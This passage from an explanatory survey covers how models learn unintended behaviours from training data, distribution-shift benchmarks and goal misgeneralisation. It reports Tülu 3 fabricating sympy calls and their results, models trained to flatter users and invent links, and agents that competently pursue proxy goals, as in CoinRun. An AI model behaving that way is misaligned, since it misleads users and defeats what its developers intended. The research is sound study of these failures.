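The commercial models' training data is secret, so outsiders can only guess why Haiku rejects correct sums. Ai2 has published all of Tülu 3's training data, and Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF (Tracing Unintended Responses via Features), to trace Tülu 3's failures to their source in that data.

To prepare the data, TURF has a language model write ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response. TURF then turns every description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar lists, and sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters.

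One language model describes a bad answer without being told what was wrong with it. A second model, which is told, picks out the described features most responsible for the failure, such as "provides extensive code examples". TURF then finds the 1,000 training responses with the closest descriptions and counts how many of their prompts fall in each cluster. The attribute of the failing prompt with the highest count is the likely trigger.

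Tülu 3 answered formally worded questions with unrequested code. TURF identified "highly formal and elaborate vocabulary" as the trigger, with 831 hits out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 per cent of those uses come from a single coding dataset.

A high count shows only a correlation, and TURF does not adjust it for how common an attribute is in the whole dataset. An attribute that appears in most training prompts could score highly for almost any behaviour. Testing whether a trigger causes a behaviour requires changing the prompt or the training data.

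One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, in 23 per cent of its prompts, compared with 0.07 per cent in the other mathematics datasets. Sympy, a program for algebra, appears in 65 per cent of that dataset's responses. Tülu 3 cannot run sympy, so it sometimes makes up both a call to the program and its result. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning, the use of sympy rose by 50 per cent and accuracy fell. The habit persisted after a later stage of training that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems.

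The format of a question also affected a test of reasoning. In some of Tülu 3's training examples, the task is to find information in a text and give a one-word answer, and the prompt has headings such as "Context:". Murray and colleagues put 1,500 logic questions in the same format, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's replies became 70 per cent shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14 per cent, while Qwen2-7B, a model with different training, hardly changed. A benchmark that used this format would underestimate how well Tülu 3 can reason.

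The best evidence of cause comes from ablations, in which researchers add or remove training data and train the model again. Tülu 3's data includes about 11,000 prompts that teach it to push back against users. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the response says they didn't. After training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, which he did. The right answer in those 250 examples was always a denial, so the rule "deny the premise of any question of this form" fitted them as well as "deny false claims".

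Murray and colleagues varied the number of these examples in the training data, and the number of true inventions that the response accepted. Wrongful denials fell when there were fewer false inventions or more true ones, and the models still rejected over 90 per cent of the false claims in every case. Wrongful denials also became less frequent overall when the researchers removed the rest of the 11,000 prompts. They evidently came from a combination of the general lesson in pushing back and the particular format of the invention questions.

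More than 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples pair a two-part mathematics problem with an answer that ends "I hope it is correct". In another ablation, the researchers removed this harmless phrase from the training data. The resulting model never used it, so the phrase had not come from pretraining.

Making the model larger did not solve the problem in the cases measured. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all trained on the same demonstrations, and all three had clearly learned the unintended patterns. Later training on preferences and rewards strengthened some patterns and weakened others, and the researchers could not predict which patterns it would strengthen or weaken.

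### Can developers fix what they did not foresee?

Murray and colleagues find their results reassuring, because a behaviour with an identifiable cause in the data can in principle be fixed. The invention experiment supports this view, as does Xiao and Aranguri's *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026), which traced a harmful behaviour in the open model OLMo 2 to particular training examples and confirmed the link by retraining on modified data.

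But removing the apparent cause does not always remove the behaviour. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee studied seven habits of a later model, OLMo 3, including using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, and telling users that their feelings are valid. They ranked the training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, removed the top 10 or 25 per cent, and trained the model again. For nearly all the habits, with refusal the clear exception, this worked about as well as removing examples at random. Only about 0.2 per cent of the examples contained phrases like "your feelings are valid", but the model used them just as often after they removed the 10 per cent of examples that seemed most responsible.

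Rosser and Lee's ranking methods could find harmful training data in a control experiment. They mixed 6,000 harmless examples with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which made a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. A language model acting as judge picked out 97 per cent of the risky examples, and removing its picks eliminated the harmful answers. Rosser and Lee suspect that OLMo 3 already had most of the seven habits from earlier training, as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. Even training on programming problems alone produced most of them. They used a shortened, low-compute form of fine-tuning on 1 per cent of the data, so their results may not carry over to full-scale training.

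The two sets of results are compatible. The pattern of denying inventions came from a few hundred peculiar examples, which developers can remove or balance. When a model can learn a habit from almost any part of its data, there is no such small set of examples to fix. Murray and colleagues' reassurance therefore applies best to narrow, odd failures.

Someone has to notice even those failures first, because SURF needs a description of the failure and TURF needs an example. TURF's 25,000 clusters of prompt attributes and, say, a hundred kinds of behaviour make 2.5 million possible pairings of trigger and behaviour. Nobody can write a test for each, and the pairings nobody would think of are the most likely to reach users.

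Some newer methods start from the data instead. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) points out that rewards compress many different aims into a single number, so developers have little idea what models will learn from their data. Goodfire, the company behind the research, describes its method in *Predictive Data Debugging*. The method examines which concepts a model represents internally as it processes the preferred and rejected answers in a dataset, and uses them to predict which behaviours training will strengthen. Goodfire reports that the predictions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in what models learned. It sells tools based on the method, so independent tests would be valuable.

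Its examples of unforeseen cases come from an open dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs. One cluster of pairs rewarded detailed stories about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. Another trained models to flatter users who wrote profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Goodfire's general tests for flattery had shown almost no change, because the effect was confined to that subject. The company could not fully remove the models' flattery or their tendency to invent web links in answers on sensitive topics.

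Developers may discover that a model has learned the wrong thing only after they release it. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and the company noticed that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward had tended to favour answers that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy answers made up 2.5 per cent of the total but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, and the habit had also spread to answers outside that style.

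OpenAI could find this cause partly because mentions of goblins are easy to count. A slight bias in medical or financial advice would leave no obvious word to search for. The company removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. That model had the same habit, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress it.

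## How far does performance fall when the data change?

Developers cannot foresee every case in which a model will fail, but they can test it under new conditions and measure how much accuracy it loses. Researchers have done this with thousands of models. A large loss does not prove that a model learned the wrong concept, because a boat detector that relies on hulls may still miss boats in pencil sketches if its training data included no sketches. To interpret the loss, researchers need to know what changed between training and testing.

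### Kinds of shift

Let x be a picture and y its label. The training distribution gives each pair a probability p(x, y), which splits into two factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x) = p(y) · p(x | y),

where p(y | x) is the probability of the label given the picture, and p(x | y) is the probability of the picture given the label.

In an input shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) does not. For example, designers might train a system on photographs and test it on sketches, where the correct label for a boat is still "boat". A lack of training examples alone can lower accuracy substantially. In one comparison in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026), ordinary training reached 84.1 per cent accuracy with many training examples, 62.7 per cent with few and 48.3 per cent with none.

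In a label shift, p(y) changes but each class looks the same as before. Suppose only 5 per cent of the pictures at a new site show a boat, instead of half. The water rule still gets 98 per cent right, because it was equally accurate on both classes. But only 72 per cent of the pictures it labels as boats now show one. A detector that recognised hulls and made mistakes on 2 per cent of each class would have the same figures, so they can't be used to distinguish the two under this shift.

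The relation between input and label, p(y | x), can also change. If the harbour office decides to count only boats afloat, a dinghy on a trailer gets a new label. Every detector that learned the old labels correctly will then mislabel it.

In the boatyard, boats still have hulls but no longer have water under them. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) divides the input in such cases into a core part, whose distribution within each class stays the same, and a spurious part, whose distribution within each class changes. Anyone who sees the whole picture can still label it as before, so this is only an input shift for the hull rule, but for a detector that uses only the water, the relation between input and label has changed.

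*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) illustrates two kinds of change in the data with a classifier of gender in photographs. When everyone in the training pictures had black hair, the classifier became less confident about people with grey hair. When hair colour matched gender in training and the match was reversed in the test, the classifier's answers reversed too. Only the second result shows that it was using hair colour to tell men from women. A test for shortcuts therefore needs a correlation that reverses or becomes much weaker. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives this condition mathematically.

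### The founding benchmarks

The mildest shift is a new test set made in the same way as the old one. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, which ImageNet had also used, and chose images uploaded in a similar period. Paid workers checked the images under the original instructions. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test, and the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures, the losses ranged from 3 to 15 points.

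The obvious suspicion was that years of competition had tuned models to the old test images. In that case the latest models should have gained least on the new test. Instead, the new ImageNet score was approximately

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

in percentage points, so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

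Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to small differences in how people had selected the images. To check this, they made three versions of the test from the same pool of candidates, choosing images by the share of workers who had picked each one as an example of its class.

| Choice of images | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |
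| At least 70% of workers picked them | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs. The images that fewer people picked were also harder for the models, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the original test's share was only 71 per cent. One possible reason is chance. With about ten workers per image, some doubtful images will happen to be picked by a high share of them, and a pool with many doubtful candidates will produce more such images.

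*Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) also attributes much of the drop in accuracy on shifted tests to a larger number of confusing images. Some contain a misleading clue to one class, such as sea, which suggests a ship. Others have features common to several classes. Combining the answers of several networks helped with the second kind.

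ObjectNet was a harder test. Andrei Barbu and colleagues designed it to reduce common biases, such as objects appearing against typical backgrounds. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are also in ImageNet, and leading models did about 40 to 45 per cent worse on it than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticises the original test for giving object classifiers whole cluttered scenes. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports Ali Borji's finding that much of the loss disappeared when the models saw each object in isolation. This is consistent with models relying on backgrounds, but isolating an object also removes the other objects in the scene, and a model may have been marked wrong for correctly naming one of those.

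*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects datasets whose training and test data differ in ways that arise in practical applications. In one, models are trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. In another, they are tested on wildlife photographs from automatic cameras at new locations, and in a third, on tissue samples from a new hospital.

Many researchers had by then proposed training methods for such problems, often by comparing several sources of data to find patterns common to all of them. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed to compare nine methods on seven datasets under the same conditions. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error, did as well as the specialised methods when carried out carefully. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*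 (2022) reports an average accuracy over five of the datasets of 63.3 per cent for ordinary training and between 60.9 and 63.6 per cent for four specialised methods.

Newer methods do somewhat better. PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Models train on three of these styles and are tested on the fourth. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83.8 per cent for ordinary training and 87.3 per cent for the best method. Ordinary training scored 95.9 per cent on photographs but only 77.1 per cent on sketches.

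### Accuracy on the line

The straight line that Recht and colleagues found turned out to be common. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on held-out data and then on shifted data. They converted both accuracies with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, which expresses a share as a distance along a bell curve (50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 98 per cent about 2). Plotted against each other, the converted scores usually lay close to a single line. The fit, measured by R² (1 is perfect), was 0.996 for 219 ImageNet models on the remade test and 0.984 for 162 models on the satellite images.

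Most models lost accuracy, but by a predictable amount. Models with larger networks, more training data or longer training still followed the same linear relation between accuracy on held-out data and accuracy after the shift. Ordinary training changes that raise the first therefore also raise the second. Some researchers also took this pattern as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare, since a model that scored well on held-out data because of a shortcut should do worse when the shortcut fails.

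Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the line. Each class is a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres of the clouds by α, multiplies their width by γ, and also moves the centres in a random direction. For a classifier that draws a straight boundary between the clouds,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

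If α/γ is 0.7, a classifier with 95 per cent accuracy falls to 87.5 per cent, and one with 98 per cent falls to 92.5 per cent. The random movement has almost no effect because, with so many dimensions, it is nearly at right angles to the direction the classifier uses. But a move to a boatyard changes the water, which is what a water detector uses. That change is not in a random direction, so this model gives no reason to expect a line there.

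### When a better score predicts a worse one

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to the linear pattern. Models that scored 95 per cent on tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent on tissue from a new hospital. This looks like the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues described. The linear fit was also weak when the researchers added random noise to CIFAR-10 images (R² = 0.44), but it was much stronger when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images (R² = 0.93).

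The relation between held-out scores and scores after a shift can even become negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the type of site was correlated with the region. When they also made many of the training labels wrong and trained the models until they fitted every label, those with better held-out scores did worse after the shift. The relation stayed positive if the labels were clean or if training stopped before the models had memorised the errors. To memorise a wrong label, a model has to use details unrelated to the class. Those details do little harm on similar pictures, but they can cause errors when a shift changes them. In a simplified version of the experiment, more training data improved the held-out score but lowered the score after the shift, because the number of wrong labels grew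 too.

Even if the line is real, we may learn little from it about shortcuts. Suppose one detector recognises hulls and is right 90 per cent of the time everywhere, while another follows the water rule.

| Place | Boat pictures with water | Other pictures with water | Hull detector | Water detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training collection | 98% | 2% | 90% | 98% |
| Another harbour | 95% | 5% | 90% | 95% |
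| Boatyard beside a canal | 10% | 50% | 90% | 30% |

If the designers tested only at the other harbour, they would conclude that the detector with the better held-out score also copes better with a shift. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most popular benchmarks are like the other harbour. They derive the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and show that the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after the shift disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed that correlation.

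*Spawrious* (2023) makes a similar point about the satellite images in WILDS. The mix of labels differs between African and other regions, but the test uses later images instead of reversing this correlation between region and label. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example in which a correlation does matter. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs partly from the chest tubes that doctors insert after diagnosis, so it could miss patients who had not yet been treated.

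When researchers do reverse a correlation, the losses are much larger. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports results on the red and green digits described earlier. Ordinary training scored 21.1 per cent, thirteen specialised methods scored between 20.3 and 27.6 per cent, and the paper's own method scored 59.9 per cent. Ordinary training again matched most of the specialised methods, but only because they also did badly. The test is a little unfair as a measure of common sense, though. Because a quarter of the labels were wrong, colour predicted the training labels better than shape did, and a person who saw only those examples might also have chosen colour.

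*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found the same pattern with medical data. Models trained in the ordinary way did worse than chance when the researchers reversed an artificial shortcut, but specialised methods did significantly better only when the shortcut had been extremely strong.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such failures inside standard benchmarks. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and used a program to select the shifted test cases on which better models did worse. The correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy after the shift was 0.86 across all 71,433 chest X-rays from a new source, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For example, models with better overall scores did worse on patients with certain conditions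 of the lining of the lungs. The subsets were smaller in other datasets, at about a quarter of the wildlife photographs and 6 per cent of the PACS test images.

A search through so many cases could find a negative correlation by luck. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues selected the cases using some of the models and measured the correlation on others. Random subsets of cases still had a positive correlation, and the cases that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. This is good evidence of a systematic pattern, but shortcuts may not explain all of it. Hospitals may label X-rays differently, and a model that has learned one hospital's conventions precisely will disagree more with another's.

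### Did web-scale models learn better concepts?

If most models lie on a line, a model above it has gained something that a better held-out score does not explain. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), which tested 204 models, calls this effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy predicted from the held-out score.

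On Recht and colleagues' line, a model that scores 75 per cent on the old test should score about 63 per cent on the new one. If it scores 70, its effective robustness is 7 points. This measure can mislead by itself. A change that lowers the old score from 75 to 50 and the new one from 63 to 40 leaves the model almost 5 points above the line, even though it now does worse on both tests. The paper therefore also reports relative robustness, which is how much a change to the model raises or lowers its accuracy on the new test (here −23 points). Few of the 204 models had positive values on both measures, and none had large ones on both.

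The largest gains came in 2021 from CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned to match images from the web with their captions. CLIP can classify pictures without further training if the user describes the classes in words. On tests of how well ImageNet models handle shifted data, it did far better than models with the same ImageNet score. But its advantage depended on the test. Miller and colleagues found that on remade CIFAR-10 tests, two CLIP models did only slightly better than expected from their scores on the original test.

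CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that its gains in robustness depended on which images it had trained on. The size of its training set, its use of language and its training objective, each tested separately, did not explain them. This raised the suspicion that the sketches and paintings in the tests were new to ImageNet models but not to CLIP.

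Two experiments seem to disagree about how much CLIP depends on training images that resemble the test images. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that were closer to the test images than any ImageNet image was, and trained new models on the rest. The new models lost little accuracy and remained far more robust than ImageNet models. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) instead removed whole styles, such as drawings and other renditions. It trained CLIP models on the remaining natural images, about 57 million of them, and compared these models with others trained on the same number of images in mixed styles. The models trained only on natural images did much worse on renditions at every scale tested. Replacing 13 or 16 million of the natural images with renditions greatly improved results on renditions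 and had little effect on results on natural images.

The results are compatible, because removing the closest matches to a test sketch of a boat still leaves plenty of other sketches in the training data. CLIP apparently needed training images in the same style, but not near-copies of the test images. This ability is useful and goes beyond memorising the test, but it is weaker than recognising boats in a style absent from the training data, which is what the benchmarks seemed to measure.

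### Recent models and the gap to people

The same doubt affects tests of newer models. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) concludes that the standard benchmarks are now too easy for large models, possibly because the pretraining data already contained their images. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models, which process both images and text, on the subsets where ordinary models that did better on images like their training data did worse on images that differed from it. The vision-language models that scored higher on the first set of images again tended to score higher on the second (correlations of 0.62 to 1.00). The researchers warn against reading this as robustness, since the models may have trained on both sets of images or on neither.

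*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two fairly small open models, Llama 3.2 with 11 billion parameters and Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion, on images with misleading correlations. As the share of these images grew, the models improved on kinds of misleading correlation that were not in the fine-tuning data. But they got worse on images without misleading correlations, which may mean they had swapped one shortcut for another.

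Text classifiers show a similar trade-off. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compared ordinary training with a method that looks for stable patterns, using three kinds of artificial shortcut in each of three datasets. In all nine cases, ordinary training scored 2.2 to 11.7 points higher on held-out data but 6.9 to 58.1 points lower once the shortcut reversed. For question answering, *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that tests on shifted data reveal such failures. It compares the test results with shortcuts already documented in the models.

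People seem to lose much less accuracy than models under mild shifts. Recht and colleagues had people classify CIFAR-10 images that were especially hard for the models, and average human accuracy was about the same on the old and new images. Miller and colleagues also report similar human scores on the original and remade tests. They found that part of the models' loss came from training on the original data, because ImageNet models that had never trained on CIFAR-10 lost less. Those models still did somewhat worse on the remade images, so the new images were also harder for machines, though apparently not for people.

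These comparisons involve models from 2021 or earlier, so they can't show how large the gap is for the strongest systems of 2026. They also favour people, because people chose and labelled the images and left out any that most of them found confusing. A fairer comparison would give people and models the same unfamiliar images and establish the right answers by other means, such as a later scan that shows whether a patient's lung had collapsed.

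## Can a system keep its skills and pursue the wrong goal?

An accuracy score shows how often a system makes errors but not what it does instead. This matters most for agents, which take one action after another. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind agent that failed in two very different ways. The agent moved through a simulated landscape full of obstacles and had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which changed between episodes. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, a second character controlled by a program often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

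When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. It would have scored far better by moving at random. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop following.

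The upside-down view made the agent incompetent, but with the bad guide it was still competent and did something nobody wanted. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in new conditions competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The pinball network described earlier had a different fault. It scored very well because its reward favoured nudging the table, whereas this agent had the right reward and scored badly on it.

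### Intended and behavioural objectives

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definition of goal misgeneralisation. Reinforcement learning means training on rewards. Suppose designers train an agent to maximise a reward R, and conditions then change. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the agent still acts capably but now earns little of R because it appears to optimise a different reward, R′. Langosco and colleagues call R the intended objective and R′ the behavioural objective.

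To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

The first sum is over possible rewards and assumes that the path is an attempt to earn one of them. The second is over fixed rules d for choosing actions, which need not serve any purpose. The weights η measure how plausible each reward or rule was beforehand. An agent misgeneralises its goal if its reward is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device.

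In a small grid of squares, this test worked as intended. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. For an agent that got stuck after the researchers moved its starting point, the probability was 0.07. The calculation is impractical in larger worlds, so the other experiments rely on watching what the agent does.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur only if training is varied enough to teach skills that still work in new situations, and if some other objective coincides with the intended one during training but not afterwards. Both conditions are common, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training which is ambiguous between two goals can produce this failure. These conditions do not make the failure inevitable, because the outcome also depends on the agent's inductive bias.

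### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates many varied levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the character always started on the left and the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. An agent would therefore earn the same reward on every level whether it was trying to get the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

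Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still dealt competently with monsters and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers saw the same behaviour in ten training runs with different random seeds.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes touch it by accident, so the researchers also measured how often their agent missed an invisible coin. It missed the visible coin less often, which suggests that it was not completely indifferent to the coin. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent scored almost the same whether the coin was visible or not.

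Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in up to 20 per cent of levels. When 2 per cent of levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test, and larger shares helped further. The boat collection also had 2 per cent of mismatched pictures, but levels that vary so much are harder to store as exceptions than those pictures are.

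A little variety in training does not always stop an agent from learning the wrong goal. In one maze game, the agent was a mouse that had to reach a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. After training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then trained agents with the cheese placed at random within an area around the corner, and these agents still relied on location unless the area was quite large.

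The CoinRun agent's behaviour fits the rule "go right", but it also fits "go to the wall at the end of the level". The agent had two parts, an actor that chose actions and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates, which guided the actor's training, were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. An actor with the critic's objective would have stayed there, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

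An agent can also learn to pursue something that is only a means to the intended goal. In another game, an agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

An agent could still score low in such a test because it is incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore checks whether its low-scoring agents do well at the substitute goal. In the key game, the paper counts the keys an agent carries on levels where the agent can reach at most three chests. Carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent is collecting them for their own sake.

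The coin is still the usual example of goal misgeneralisation, for instance in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers also use it to test remedies. One remedy, in *CoinRun* (2023), lets the agent keep learning in the new levels without rewards.

### A language model that asks "What's 6?"

Shah and colleagues extend the definition to systems trained without rewards. They use "goal" to mean only a task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as performing well. A failure meets their definition only if the system could achieve the intended goal in the new conditions after a quick adjustment, such as a different prompt or a little fine-tuning. Otherwise they count it as a failure of capability.

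Their example without reinforcement learning is Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. They gave it a prompt with ten sample dialogues. In each, a user asks for the value of an expression with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, and the model asks for both values before answering. Gopher had to learn the task from the prompt, with no change to its parameters. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 only after the user replied.

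All ten samples fitted both "ask for whatever you need to know" and "ask at least one question before you answer". The prompt also included an instruction to give the value once Gopher knew all the variables, which should have ruled out the second rule. "Goal" is a loose term for the result, though, since Gopher may have been copying the format of the samples.

An agent's own success can also change the conditions it faces. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent collected apples for reward while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields that destroyed them. Researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters and did not have this problem.

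Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the failure. The examples prove that goal misgeneralisation can happen but give little evidence of how often it does. They also do not show how to predict which goal an agent will learn.

### Predicting goals from a training history

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make such predictions for agents in mazes. Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid containing a goal object, such as a red cross. The agent saw the maze as an image. It earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that did not reach it. There were 12 possible goals, since the object could be black, red or blue and could be a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring.

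Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goals. They then trained a copy of each agent further on each of the eight red or black goals, which added 96 agents for a total of 108. To test the agents, they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent for 100 episodes on every pair.

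Nothing in the training required the agents to choose consistently. Brown and Young tested for this by giving each object a score s for each agent, with

P(A rather than B) = 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If an agent chooses A over B in 73 per cent of cases and B over C in 73 per cent, each difference in scores is 1. The difference between A and C must then be 2, so the agent should choose A over C in 88 per cent of cases. If it preferred C to A instead, no set of scores would fit its choices. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. For 89.7 per cent of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often. This average leaves out near-ties. It covers 298 agents, including 190 trained under further conditions, most of them with a second object in the maze as a distraction.

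The agents therefore had fairly stable preferences between objects they had never had to choose between. These preferences depended on each feature's salience, meaning how strongly it influenced what the agent learned. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and black, the colour of the walls, mattered least. Colour can matter more than shape, though. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time.

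Early goals also persisted through later training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the later training had not rewarded either. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and preferences for new features were weaker. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross. This resembles the gradient starvation described earlier.

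Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It simulates training with ten hidden, or latent, numbers in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. In a simplified version, every feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises that object's value to a fixed target and divides the increase between its two features in proportion to their salience:

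new value = old value + (target − goal's old value) · (feature's salience / total salience of the goal).

Suppose the target is 6, crosses have salience 2, and red and diamonds each have salience 1, roughly the proportions Brown and Young found. All values start at zero.

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 4 | 2 | 3 |
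| Red cross, then red diamond | 4 | 4 | 2 |

In the second row, training on the red diamond first gives red and diamonds a value of 3 each. The red cross is then already worth 3, so the second stage adds only 3 more points, 2 to crosses and 1 to red. Given a choice between a black diamond and a black cross, this agent would tend to choose the diamond, even though its most recent goal was a cross. An agent trained in the opposite order would tend to choose the cross. The order would make no difference if the two goals shared no feature, as with a blue diamond and a red cross. Brown and Young likewise saw strong effects of order only when the goals shared a feature.

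The full method also allows training on one feature to raise or lower the value of another. It uses 57 adjustable numbers, which are the same for all 298 agents, and each agent's training history. It correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7 per cent of pairs, again excluding near-ties. When Brown and Young counted only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the two objects, accuracy was 79.0 per cent. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, the method still predicted the choices of agents with two stages much better than a uniform guess.

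A version that used only the last stage was right in 77.3 per cent of pairs, so the earlier training mattered. But a version that used both stages but not their order was right in 87.1 per cent, almost as many as the full method. The order of training can change an individual agent considerably, but it explains little of the variation in these experiments.

### Did the agent ever have the intended goal?

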